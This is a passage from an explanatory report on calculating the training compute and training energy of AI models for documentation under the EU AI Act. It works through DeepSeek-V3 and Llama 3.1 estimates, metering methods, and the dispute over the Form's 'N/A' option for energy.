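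*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek staff, gives a closer count of about 250 billion operations per token. The simple formula gives 222 billion, partly because it leaves out attention. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, the closer count comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The same paper reports that each GPU achieved 385 trillion operations per second, or 38.94% of its peak. The hardware method then gives:

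2,664,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.3894 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The two results match because both calculations use the same figure for operations per token, so the match does not confirm the result. DeepSeek's utilisation is a model FLOP utilisation, which developers calculate by multiplying the operations per token by the tokens processed per second and dividing by the peak speed. Multiplying it by the peak speed and the training time therefore reuses the operations per token. An independent check would need a utilisation figure from another source, such as the chips' counters.

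Zhao and colleagues also report a utilisation of 43.73% for the same run. The two figures differ in how attention is counted. A language model relates each token only to earlier ones, so half of the attention calculation is unnecessary, and developers can count either the necessary half or all of it. Counting all of it raises the total to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The annex does not specify which method to use.

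These totals cover only pre-training. DeepSeek used another 119,000 GPU-hours to train the model to handle longer inputs and 5,000 on post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Both count towards training compute because they change the model's parameters. At the same utilisation, they would bring the total to about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's GPU-hour figures leave out earlier research and trial runs, which the annex also excludes.

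### Which peak speed to use

DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's matrix multiplications, which make up the bulk of the computation, and 16 bits or more for attention and some other sensitive parts. Using 8 bits does not change the number of operations a provider reports, but it roughly doubles the GPU's peak speed, and the hardware method requires a single figure for peak speed.

If the provider has measured the speed it achieved, using the 16-bit or the 8-bit peak makes no difference to the result. DeepSeek's 385 trillion operations per second is 39% of the 16-bit peak or 19.5% of the 8-bit peak, and multiplying either peak by its percentage gives the same speed. The choice does change the result when someone takes the peak speed from the chip's data sheet and assumes the utilisation.

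| Method for V3's pre-training | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Formula with active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek's operations per token | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Hardware, 16-bit peak, assumed 50% utilisation | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Hardware, 8-bit peak, assumed 50% utilisation | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Formula with all parameters (wrong for this model) | 6.0 × 10^25 |

Including the later training stages raises the 8-bit estimate to 9.9 × 10^24, and assuming 60% utilisation raises it further to 1.2 × 10^25, above the legal threshold. That utilisation is within the range that Erben and colleagues give as usual, and they advise using the peak speed for the training run's number format. But their range comes from a 2022 analysis, and Zhao and colleagues say that no open large model had used 8-bit training before V3. Until there is a comparable range for 8-bit training, it is safer to pair an assumed utilisation with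 the 16-bit peak.

When a chip uses several number formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format. They accept that this may overestimate compute, which they consider the cautious choice for a rule about risk. A measured speed is better for an entry that is supposed to be accurate.

### The 30% margin

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported number. It allows this margin because providers may struggle to be precise, for example when they estimate before training ends. Orrick lists the margin as an addition to the final Guidelines; the draft allowed approximations but set no margin.

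A provider that reports 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore stating that the true amount lies between about 2.6 and 4.8 × 10^24. For V3, the active-parameter formula and the 16-bit hardware estimate both fall inside this range. The 8-bit estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 has a range of 6.6 to 12.4 × 10^24, which does not include 3.7 × 10^24, so a provider with DeepSeek's measurements could not defend the 8-bit estimate.

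The margin allows two acceptable estimates of the same model's training compute to differ by a factor of almost 1.9, if one is 30% below the true value and the other 30% above it. The Form asks for two significant figures, so an entry can look much more exact than it is.

Because of the margin of error, if an estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true amount could be above or below the 10^25 threshold. The annex does not specify whether the provider should apply the threshold to its central estimate or to the top of the range. Using the central estimate is the simpler reading, but a provider with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 would be wise to refine its calculation or contact the AI Office.

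In return for this freedom, the Commission expects providers to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty. For a model like V3, a useful record would give:

- the number of active parameters and the tokens processed at each stage
- the peak speed used, and the number format it belongs to
- how the provider obtained the utilisation, and whether it counted attention in full
- how it treated recomputed activations
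- which synthetic data it counted, and how it estimated the discarded part

Without these details, a later reader could not tell whether two providers' numbers differ because of their models or because of their arithmetic.

Erben and colleagues wanted a stricter system in which every provider would report both a hardware estimate and an architecture estimate. In 23 models with enough published data, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They propose combining the estimates, but specify a geometric mean in the main text and a harmonic mean in the annex. The choice hardly matters for V3, where the active-parameter formula and the 16-bit hardware estimate at an assumed 50% also differ by a factor of about 1.4, and both means round to 3.9 × 10^24. The main benefit of reporting two estimates would be that a large gap reveals a mistake, as it does for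 Model H. The Commission did not adopt the proposal, so providers need only use one method.

The study also suggested that providers need not track small items in detail if together they make up less than 20% of the total, but the annex contains no such exemption. A provider that omitted V3's later training stages, about 4% of its GPU-hours, would be well within the 30% margin but would leave out compute that the annex says to include.

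### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

These rules work best when pre-training accounts for nearly all the compute, as it did until recently. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training for Llama 3.1 405B. Post-training took 0.2% of the GPU-hours for DeepSeek's V3, but about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model, R1. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or compute. Post-training's share of compute at other companies is therefore hard to establish, and a provider cannot assume that its own post-training is negligible.

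Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the change. The model generates several answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek's version compares each answer's score with the average for its group. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the scores provide no basis for favoring any of them, but generating the answers still takes just as much compute.

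The annex does not make clear whether generating these answers counts as training compute under the narrower definition. One could argue that it contributes directly to parameter updates because there would be no update without it, or that only the passes that calculate the update do so. Erben and colleagues offer a clearer test, which counts a computation if it changes the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating answers in reinforcement learning meets the second condition.

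One example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move about 10^11, so generating the data took roughly 540 times as much compute as learning from it. A definition that excluded generation would leave out almost all of this compute. The cumulative definition clearly includes both, because both contributed to the model's abilities.

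The architecture formula also needs adjusting. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. Take the annex's own case of keeping 10 samples out of 100, and assume that the generating model is the same size as the trained one and that all samples are equally long. For every token it keeps, the provider has generated ten:

(10 × 2) + 6 = 26 operations per parameter

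This is more than four times what 6 · P · D gives. If the provider keeps only one sample in 100, the total is 206. A provider that applies the simple formula to its training tokens would underestimate this stage's compute by far more than the 30% margin allows, though the effect on the model's total compute depends on the stage's size.

Generating synthetic data probably added little to V3's total training compute. DeepSeek used about 1.5 million examples for fine-tuning, many of them generated by an internal version of R1 and then filtered. It did not publish how many it rejected. If each example had 10,000 tokens, DeepSeek generated ten candidates for each, and the generator had 37 billion active parameters, generation would have taken about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3% of the total. The same calculation for trillions of synthetic pre-training tokens would give a much larger figure.

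During reinforcement learning, chips generate text one token at a time and spend much of that time waiting for data from memory, as Zhao and colleagues explain, so utilisation is usually much lower than in pre-training. A provider using the hardware method should therefore calculate each stage separately, because applying one utilisation figure to all its GPU-hours will overstate the compute used for reinforcement learning.

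*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to drop the requirement to count compute used to generate synthetic data. It argued that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and that isolating the compute behind the part they use is "technically infeasible". The Commission's rule partly addresses this objection, because a provider that counts discarded data does not have to isolate the compute for the data it kept. The paper also asked that providers be free to use robust estimation methods, which the final Guidelines allow.

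Erben and colleagues would also leave out the compute used to generate most synthetic data, for a different reason. They treat generating a dataset like any other data collection, because the dataset keeps its value after training and can be used for many other models. They acknowledge that the Act's preamble includes synthetic data generation in cumulative compute, which left the Commission little room to exclude it entirely.

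The Commission's compromise leaves some difficulties. The annex does not say whether a developer that trains five models on one private dataset should count all the compute used to generate it toward each model. The rule applies regardless of who generated the data, so a provider that buys a private dataset would need the compute figure from the seller. Because publicly accessible data is exempt, a provider could also lower its total by publishing a dataset. The Commission exempts this data because public synthetic text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

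### Whether the Guidelines have changed

The Commission has promised to review the Guidelines when experience, technology or court rulings make it necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. Its FAQ still gives the July 2025 thresholds and mentions no revision, but this is weak evidence that nothing has changed. The page is undated and still describes the template for training-content summaries as under development, while the Guidelines refer to it as something the Commission provides. Anyone preparing an entry should check the Commission's website for a newer annex, particularly for changes to the list of exclusions.

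## Calculating training energy

The Commission has an annex on training compute but none on training energy, so a provider has to choose its own method. Metering the electricity is the most reliable. Without meter readings, a provider can multiply its GPU-hours by the power that each GPU and the equipment around it drew. If the GPU-hours are missing too, the provider can convert training compute into energy, which is the least reliable method.

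| Method | Data it needs | Who usually holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Metered electricity | Readings for the servers and network, and the PUE | The data centre operator, or a cloud company that runs its own buildings |
| GPU-hours and power | GPU-hours, power per GPU, server overhead, PUE | The developer has the GPU-hours and can log GPU power; the cloud company or data centre has the rest |
| Conversion from FLOP | Training compute, peak speed and utilisation, then the same power, overhead and PUE | The developer; outsiders can estimate some of it |

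A developer with its own data centres has all of this, but one that rents computing may have little beyond the GPU-hours on its invoice. Large cloud companies rarely disclose their loads, as *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) points out, and companies that rent out data-centre space often cannot see the power use of individual servers. Missing supplier data can be a valid reason to enter "N/A" in the Form's energy field.

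According to *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), developers usually cannot retrieve power readings months or years after a training run. Providers that must document older models by August 2027 may therefore have to calculate training energy.

### Metered electricity

The formula for metered electricity is short:

E = M · PUE

E is the training energy and M is the metered electricity use of the run's servers and network equipment. A meter on the whole building already includes cooling, so its reading needs no PUE adjustment, but someone has to work out the run's share of the total.

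EU reporting rules require data centres to measure energy use at the uninterruptible power supply, the equipment that bridges power cuts, or otherwise at the units that distribute power to the racks. The equipment at either point can serve many customers. Ebert and colleagues recommend measuring AI's energy use at the servers instead, but note that many data centres have no meters there. In Germany, operators must tell each customer once a year how much energy is directly attributable to that customer. A developer could use that figure, but would still have to divide it among its training runs and other work.

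Multiplying a meter reading by the PUE counts cooling twice if the reading already includes cooling equipment. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk et al., 2024) reports power measurements for an eight-GPU server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The server's rack also powers a cooling unit in its rear door. A reading for the whole rack would include that unit, and multiplying by the PUE would count it again. One sign of this mistake is a total above the rated power of the equipment.

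GPUs also have built-in power sensors, which a developer can read without the data centre's help. Vercellino and colleagues cite Nvidia's stated error of ±5%. But *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues in which the sensors on A100s and H100s monitored only about 25% of the running time. Correcting for the gaps changed the measured energy by 35% on average. The gaps probably matter less in a steady run of several weeks, where the unmonitored moments resemble the monitored ones, than in short tests.

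An energy counter that silently returns zero is a worse error, because it makes a training run look very efficient. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) describes software that guards against this by storing the source of every energy reading with the reading. The software first tries the GPU's energy counter. If that fails, it adds up power samples, and if that also fails, it records that there is no measurement.

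GPU sensors also don't measure the energy used by the rest of the server. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) tested whether simple statistical methods could predict a whole system's energy from GPU readings, and found average errors of 28% to 44%. The test covered inference, but GPU sensors also leave out the rest of the server during training.

### Software trackers against physical meters

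Many developers use free programs that collect sensor readings while their code runs, the best known of which is CodeCarbon. According to *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025), CodeCarbon adds the GPU and CPU readings to an estimate for memory, then multiplies the sum by the PUE. A developer who multiplies that result by a PUE again will overstate the energy.

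In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) compared CodeCarbon's estimates with readings from a basic plug-in energy meter. A workstation with one consumer GPU ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for 15 minutes each. CodeCarbon's estimates were consistently 20% to 30% too low. A calculation that assumed a constant 300 watts for the GPU gave results ranging from 40% too low for large models to 40% too high for small ones. The workstation's actual draw reached 534 watts.

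An earlier paper, *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023), compared four tools on several machines. CodeCarbon's figures were 80% to 102% of the meter's, CarbonTracker's 64% to 85%, Eco2AI's 50% to 68%, and experiment-impact-tracker's 13% to 63%. The last two try to count only the electricity used by a single program, which explains part of their shortfall. In one experiment, the meters on two machines took only one reading, so those percentages are rough.

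Both studies suggest that CodeCarbon's figures are usually a lower bound, but neither supports a standard correction. Fischer tested only inference, on a desktop machine whose fans, power supply and processor make up a different share of total energy use than they would in an eight-GPU server. A provider that used CodeCarbon should name the version and the PUE setting in its method description, and should check CodeCarbon's figure for at least one server against a meter.

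### GPU-hours multiplied by power

The first *LLaMA* (2023) paper, on Meta's open language models, multiplied three numbers: GPU-hours, power per GPU and PUE. This leaves out the rest of the server, so a fuller formula has a fourth term:

E = T · P · S · PUE

T is the number of GPU-hours and P is the average power of one GPU. S is the server overhead, the electricity used by all the computing equipment divided by the electricity used by the GPUs. If P is in watts, the result is in watt-hours.

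Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters from July 2024, makes a good example because its model card gives the GPU-hours. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces the card, which lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for the 405B model at 700 watts:

30.84 × 10^6 hours × 700 watts ≈ 21.6 GWh

The 21.6 GWh figure covers only the GPUs. The card describes the 700 watts as peak power "adjusted for power usage efficiency", but 700 watts is the chip's rated maximum, with nothing added for cooling. Meta may have applied the adjustment only to the emissions. Dividing the card's 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide by 21.6 GWh gives 0.41 kg per kilowatt-hour, which is consistent with either a fairly carbon-heavy grid and no adjustment or a slightly cleaner grid with the adjustment.

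H100s draw less than their rated power even in demanding training. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured 620 to 649 watts per GPU while pre-training Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. At 635 watts, the GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 405B would have used 19.6 GWh, about 9% less than at their rated power.

The power used by the rest of the equipment more than cancels that saving. Morrison and colleagues multiply GPU power by 1.74 to cover the other server parts and the network, a factor they take from Epoch AI. The alternative is to start from the measured power of a whole server. Latif and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter language model on an eight-GPU server, and Newkirk and colleagues estimate that the server drew 7.79 kilowatts on average, compared with the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kilowatts. The table applies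 each of these assumptions to Llama 3.1 405B.

| Power assumption | Without cooling | PUE 1.1 | PUE 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs only, measured 635 W | 19.6 GWh | 21.5 GWh | 23.5 GWh |
| GPUs only, rated 700 W | 21.6 GWh | 23.7 GWh | 25.9 GWh |
| Whole server, metered 7.79 kW | 30.0 GWh | 33.0 GWh | 36.0 GWh |
| GPUs at 635 W, times 1.74 | 34.1 GWh | 37.5 GWh | 40.9 GWh |
| Whole server, rated 10.2 kW | 39.3 GWh | 43.3 GWh | 47.2 GWh |

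The most plausible totals are 33 to 41 GWh, from the metered-server and 1.74 rows. These are one and a half times to almost twice the total calculated from the model card's numbers. The 1.74 row is higher partly because its factor includes network equipment outside the server. Epoch AI's other estimate, that GPUs account for about 40% of a data centre's power, would raise the total to 49 GWh. Meta built its own servers and the model card gives no PUE for this run, so outsiders cannot narrow the range much further.

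Training energy is overstated when calculated from a server's rated power and understated when calculated from the rated power of its GPUs alone. Newkirk and colleagues found that estimates of server power based on manufacturers' ratings were off by 27% to 37%. Even their most demanding workload averaged 76% of the server's rated power. Their statistical model, fitted to seven training workloads on H100 servers, had an average error of 11.4%.

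An error in the GPU-hours produces a proportional error in the energy figure. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, attributed 39.3 million GPU-hours to the 405B model, but that is the model card's total for three models of different sizes. Using that total would raise the GPU-only figure to 27.5 GWh. The same article mentions 16,384 GPUs and more than 54 days of pre-training. Exactly 54 days on that many GPUs is 21.2 million GPU-hours, and 30.84 million would take about 78 days. Comparing GPU-hours with training duration is a quick check, and both numbers already belong in the Form's training-time field.

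### When one power figure is not enough

Power also varies over the course of a run. In an earlier study, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) logged GPU power several times a second. It stayed above 600 watts during training and fell to just over 100 watts whenever the software saved a copy of the model. On a large cluster, the GPUs pause together. Willison, in *llama 3 training*, quotes Meta's engineers on swings of tens of megawatts. A few spot readings could miss the pauses or catch too many of them, so a provider needs an average over a long period.

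Differences between training stages are larger still. Morrison, Smith and Strubell give these figures for Olmo 3:

| Stage | Power per H100 |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 620–649 W |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 560–660 W |
| Fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers | 272–361 W |
| Reinforcement learning, GPUs generating answers | about 600 W |
| Reinforcement learning, GPUs updating the model | 130–220 W |

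During reinforcement learning, the GPUs that update the model spend about 75% of their time waiting for the others to finish generating answers. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the updating GPUs ran for 27,400 hours. With the study's overhead and PUE included, their estimated energy use is 40 MWh at the rated 700 watts but 12 MWh at the measured power. Using rated power would cause only a small error in Olmo 3's total, because pre-training accounts for most of it. The error would matter much more for a model that spent half its GPU-hours on reinforcement learning.

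Multiplying GPU power by a fixed factor to account for server overhead also becomes inaccurate when GPUs are waiting. Vercellino and colleagues measured 72.5 watts for an idle H100, which comes to 580 watts for eight. Latif and colleagues measured 1,860 watts for an idle server, more than three times as much. The two measurements come from different machines, but they suggest that a factor of 1.74 understates overhead at low power. Adding a constant number of watts per server may work better. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) compared GPU sensors with external meters for two types of GPU and found a roughly constant gap between their readings.

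### Converting FLOP into energy

A provider that has only a compute figure can first convert it into GPU-hours:

E = C / (3,600 · H · U) · P · S · PUE

GPU-hours equal C / (3,600 · H · U), where C, H and U are the compute, peak speed and utilisation from the hardware method for training compute.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Llama 3.1 405B as having a standard dense architecture, so this formula suits it. With 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the H100's 16-bit peak and the Commission's example utilisation of 50%, the formula gives 21.3 million GPU-hours. At 700 watts, the GPUs would use 14.9 GWh, almost a third less than the 21.6 GWh calculated from the actual GPU-hours in the model card. The actual GPU-hours imply a utilisation of about 35%.

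Anyone without the GPU-hours has to assume a utilisation rate. Across the usual range of 20% to 60%, the same compute gives 12 to 37 GWh for the GPUs alone. Using the wrong peak speed can cause an equally large error. Someone who assumed 50% of the H100's 8-bit peak, which NVIDIA gives as 1,979 trillion operations per second, would get about 7.5 GWh.

Some estimates skip GPU-hours and use a fixed amount of energy per operation. But a chip's power does not fall in proportion when it does less arithmetic, so the energy per operation varies. Enskat and Wiesner ran almost 3,000 short training runs on six types of GPU, changing the batch size (the number of examples the GPU processes at once). Going from 1 example to 128 raised utilisation by a factor of 36 to 72, but power by a factor of only 1.1 to 2.0. On the A100, each useful operation took roughly 40 times as much energy at the smallest batch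 size as at the largest.

A batch of one is unusual for large models, but Latif and colleagues found a sizeable effect at more ordinary batch sizes. They trained an image classifier twice on the same data, for the same number of passes. The server used 123 kWh with 512 images per batch and 30 kWh with 4,096. Both runs took essentially the same number of training operations, so a fixed conversion from operations to energy would have given the same result for both. The 512-image run drew less power (4.68 kW against 6.26 kW) but used more energy because it took five times as long.

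The conversion can still work well when it has been calibrated. For runs that keep the GPU busy with arithmetic, Enskat and Wiesner predicted power from utilisation with an average error of around 10% for each type of GPU. The error fell to about 1% when they fitted each number format and batch size separately. They measured these errors on the same data they used for the fit, and they did not test H100s or runs spread over several GPUs. A provider would also need to know how long its run took.

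### What to include

Even with perfect meters, two providers could report very different figures because they included different things. The Form asks for the energy "used for training" but doesn't specify what that covers. The oldest detailed example is BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that an international research collaboration trained on a French public supercomputer. The *BLOOM* (2022) paper gives 433 MWh for the final training run. It estimates that this run caused 37% of the project's computing emissions and attributes the rest to intermediate models, evaluation and other work. If all the work used equally clean electricity, the whole project took about 1,170 MWh. A separate footprint study by Luccioni and colleagues also counted the cluster's idle electricity and the manufacture of its hardware.

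The 2025 study by Morrison and colleagues was, as far as they knew, the first to measure the energy used to develop a large language model before its final training run. They counted 813 development runs for the OLMo models, the predecessors of Olmo 3, including failed runs and tests of different settings. These runs used 459 MWh, compared with 913 MWh for the final training runs. Development therefore used about half as much energy as final training, or about a third of the total. The 2026 paper overstates this share by describing it as about 50% of total compute. Both energy figures were calculated from GPU sensor readings and a PUE and exclude the rest of the server, so the true amounts were higher.

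For Olmo 3, development had grown to 82% of GPU-hours, not counting the generation of synthetic data. Depending on the boundary, the energy figure could be any of these:

| What the Olmo 3 figure includes | Energy |
|---|---|
| Pre-training of the 32-billion-parameter model | 1.4 GWh |
| All final training of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model | 1.6 GWh |
| Final training of the whole model family | 1.9 GWh |
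| The family's final training and synthetic data | 4.0 GWh |
| All of the above with experiments and failed runs | 12.3 GWh |

The synthetic data figure is the least certain. It comes from an assumed 200 watts per processor on a different supercomputer, and the published emissions imply that the study applied the main cluster's overhead and PUE to that machine too.

Frontier developers may have a similar ratio of development to training. Morrison and colleagues cite Denain and Wu's estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs accounted for 10% to 23% of research computing costs at three major AI companies. But a company's spending covers many projects, and it would be hard to match experiments to models.

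A provider's safest choice is for its energy figure to cover the same work as its compute figure. The Commission excludes failed experiments from training compute, so a provider would exclude their energy too, and could report it separately in the method description. The match cannot be exact, because the Commission also excludes some work that GPUs do during training, such as recomputing activations, and no meter can separate the electricity used for that.

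When a training run crashes, the developer restarts from the last saved copy of the model and repeats the steps since then. The architecture formula for compute counts only the steps that led to the final model, but GPU-hours and meter readings usually include the lost steps too. It is better to include the electricity for those steps in the training energy figure, because it was used in producing the model.

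Idle time is easier to overlook. A cluster of 16,384 H100s has 2,048 eight-GPU servers, which would use about 91 MWh per day at the 1.86 kilowatts that Latif and colleagues measured for an idle server. GPU-hours include idle time if they come from a cloud invoice, which covers every hour of a reservation, but not if they come from a log of training jobs, which covers only the hours when a job was running.

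The total should include networking and cooling, since the run required both. Cooling by fans inside the servers counts as server overhead rather than PUE, because the fans draw power through the same plug as the GPUs. A metered server figure already includes them. The PUE should cover the months of the run if possible. The operator of the main OLMo cluster gave a range of 1.1 to 1.2 depending on load, and the study used 1.2 to be cautious.

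A figure for training electricity should exclude chip manufacture. Studies usually report manufacturing as carbon emissions and spread them over a GPU's expected life, which is four years in both OLMo studies. For Olmo 3, manufacturing accounted for 172 of 4,251 tonnes of emissions, based on rough estimates because manufacturers do not publish the data.

Carbon figures are a poor basis for calculating energy use. BLOOM's 433 MWh produced about 25 tonnes of emissions on the French grid, but would have produced about 167 tonnes at the average US carbon intensity that the *LLaMA* paper uses. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* estimates 220 tonnes for BLOOM, higher than the published figures of 50 to 80, because of its assumptions about the location and electricity supply.

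### A check on the result

Dividing the energy by the GPU-hours gives an average power per GPU, which often reveals how someone calculated the figure. For pre-training on H100s, the measurements above suggest these ranges:

| Average power per GPU-hour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 600–650 W | Measured GPU power only |
| Exactly 700 W | Rated GPU power only |
| 660–840 W | GPU power with a PUE, but no server overhead |
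| 1,050–1,400 W | Servers and cooling included |
| Above 1,550 W | Missing GPU-hours, cooling counted twice, or other work on the same meter |

The development runs in the 2025 OLMo study come to 675 watts per GPU, which is consistent with multiplying GPU power by a PUE. Pre-training the larger Olmo 3 model comes to 1,355 watts per GPU, mostly because the 2026 study included the servers' power. A reader who compared the two energy totals directly would mistake this difference in method for a change in the hardware.

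The check cannot detect missing experiments. A provider that leaves out a failed run usually leaves out both its electricity and its GPU-hours, so the average power per GPU hardly changes.

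## Deciding what to enter when energy use is unknown

A developer that rents its computing may know little more than how many GPU-hours it bought. If the cloud company won't share its meter readings, server power or PUE, the developer must still fill in the Form's energy field. It can calculate a figure from its computational resources, as Annex XI permits, or enter "N/A" and name the type of information it lacks, as the Form permits. A member of the European Parliament has argued since July 2025 that the "N/A" option violates the Act.

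Article 53 places the documentation duty on the model provider, not the cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both, but they signed the Code as model providers, which does not commit them to give energy data to other developers who rent their machines.

### How far a provider can get without its supplier

Suppose a provider trained a model for 2 × 10^5 H100 days, or 4.8 million GPU-hours, at 35% utilisation, which is about 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The table uses the previous section's power measurements of roughly 970 to 1,100 watts for an H100 and its share of the server during pre-training. Where the PUE is unknown, the table uses the typical range of 1.1 to 1.6.

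| What the provider knows | Training energy | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, GPU-hours and a PUE of 1.2 | 5.6–6.4 GWh | 1.1 |
| Chip and GPU-hours | 5.1–8.5 GWh | 1.7 |
| Training compute only | 3.0–28 GWh | 9 |

The last row covers either A100s or H100s at 20% to 60% utilisation, on the assumption that both kinds of server have the same proportional overhead.

In the second row, the supplier has provided only an invoice, yet every value is within 25% of 6.8 GWh. The Commission accepts a 30% margin for training compute, so it would be hard to argue that an energy figure of similar quality cannot be produced. The range would be wider for a new chip that nobody outside the cloud company has measured, or for a run with a lot of reinforcement learning, when many GPUs are idle.

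The third row, however, gives a ninefold range, and a two-digit number chosen from it would look precise but mean very little. Few providers should have to rely on that row, because the Form also requires them to list hardware days by type of chip, which is the information they need for the second row.

### What the wording supports

The argument against entering "N/A" is that Annex XI has no category for a provider that gives no energy figure. A provider without a measurement may base its figure on the computational resources it used. A voluntary code cannot remove the duty to give a figure, because a regulation imposes it.

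Defenders of the Form can point to the word "may" in the fallback. Legislators could have written "shall" if they had wanted every provider to convert compute into energy. Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, also paraphrases the fallback permissively, writing that the figure "can be based on" computational resources. There is also some evidence that legislators knew the duty would be hard to meet. Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of sector for AI policy, told an event covered by Euronews (2024) that AI's effect on energy consumption had come up in the negotiations but "it was hardly possible to measure it". A bad estimate can also do harm, because a reader may compare it with metered figures and the provider risks a fine if the Commission considers it misleading.

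The argument from "may" is weak because the word governs what a provider can base its figure on, not whether it must give one. If a provider with unknown energy use didn't have to give a figure, it wouldn't need permission to use a rougher method. Orssich's remark doesn't help much either, because legislators who doubted that energy could be measured responded by accepting estimates, which is a reason to expect an estimate when there is no measurement. The harm from a poor figure is real, but a provider can reduce it by stating the range and the method. Annex XI also lets providers adjust the detail to the model's size and risk profile, but a supplier's refusal to share data is unrelated to either.

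"Computational resources" in the fallback need not mean only floating-point operations, so GPU-hours should qualify too. A provider can therefore use the better method in the second row of the table and still be within the fallback.

The best defence of the Form is that its exemption is narrow. A provider may enter "N/A" only when it *cannot* estimate its energy use because critical information is missing. If that means no reasonable estimate is possible by any method, including one from GPU-hours or compute, the Form hardly conflicts with the Act, because such a provider has neither a known nor an estimated figure to document.

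How many providers can use the exemption depends on what counts as "critical" information. If a missing meter reading is enough, any developer that rents computing could enter "N/A", and the fallback in Annex XI would have almost no use. If information is critical only when no estimate is possible without it, the exemption will apply to very few providers. Only the second meaning fits the Act, but the Form does not rule out the first. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group that promotes lower-emission software, assumes the looser meaning when it calls the exemption a loophole that could undermine disclosure.

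### How the exemption entered the Form

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, was the first version to include the Form. In the field for the amount of training energy, developers were to enter a measured or estimated number of megawatt-hours to at least two significant figures, with no alternative. The exemption was in the next field, for describing the method. If the energy use "cannot be estimated" because a cloud or hardware company has not supplied "critical information", the developer was to name the kind of information missing.

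The draft did not explain what such a developer should enter in the field above. The final Form, published in July, allows "N/A" there.

The draft already used "N/A" in several other fields to mean "not applicable". A provider could enter it for required hardware if customers reach the model only over the internet, or for maximum input size if the model has no defined limit. Training a model always uses electricity, so in the energy field "N/A" can only mean "not available". Someone scanning a set of Forms could misread it as "not applicable".

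The draft also made no similar exception for training compute or training time. Both fields required numbers, even though a developer might depend on a supplier for those too. The final version widened the heading above the energy fields to mention inference but did not add a field for inference energy.

### The complaint and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who had followed the AI Act throughout the legislative process, objected in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of digital policy, on 29 July 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* that he argued the final Code contained a loophole, added at the last minute, that contradicted the Act. He urged the Commission to fix it when assessing whether the Code was adequate.

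The explicit "N/A" was new in July, but the method field already showed in March that the drafters expected some providers to give no figure, so calling it "last-minute" is only partly fair.

The exemption was still in the Code when the Commission published its assessment on 1 August, three days after the letter. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission found the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55.

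Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. He alleged that the exemption violates the Act's binding text and makes the energy duty unenforceable. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported the complaint on 30 October.

The claim about enforcement is somewhat persuasive, because the Commission would struggle to show intent or negligence by a company that used an option in a Form the Commission itself had endorsed. The AI Office could still request the provider's hardware days and compute and make its own estimate of energy use. National authorities would have less to work with, because the compute and training-time entries they receive are so coarse that an "N/A" removes the only precise figure they would get from this part of the Form.

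On 19 February 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry officially titled "How the European Commission assessed energy consumption provisions of the Code of Practice", according to the European Ombudsman's *What's new*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* lists it as case 3162/2025/MIK. The inquiry therefore concerned the Commission's conduct, not any company's documentation.

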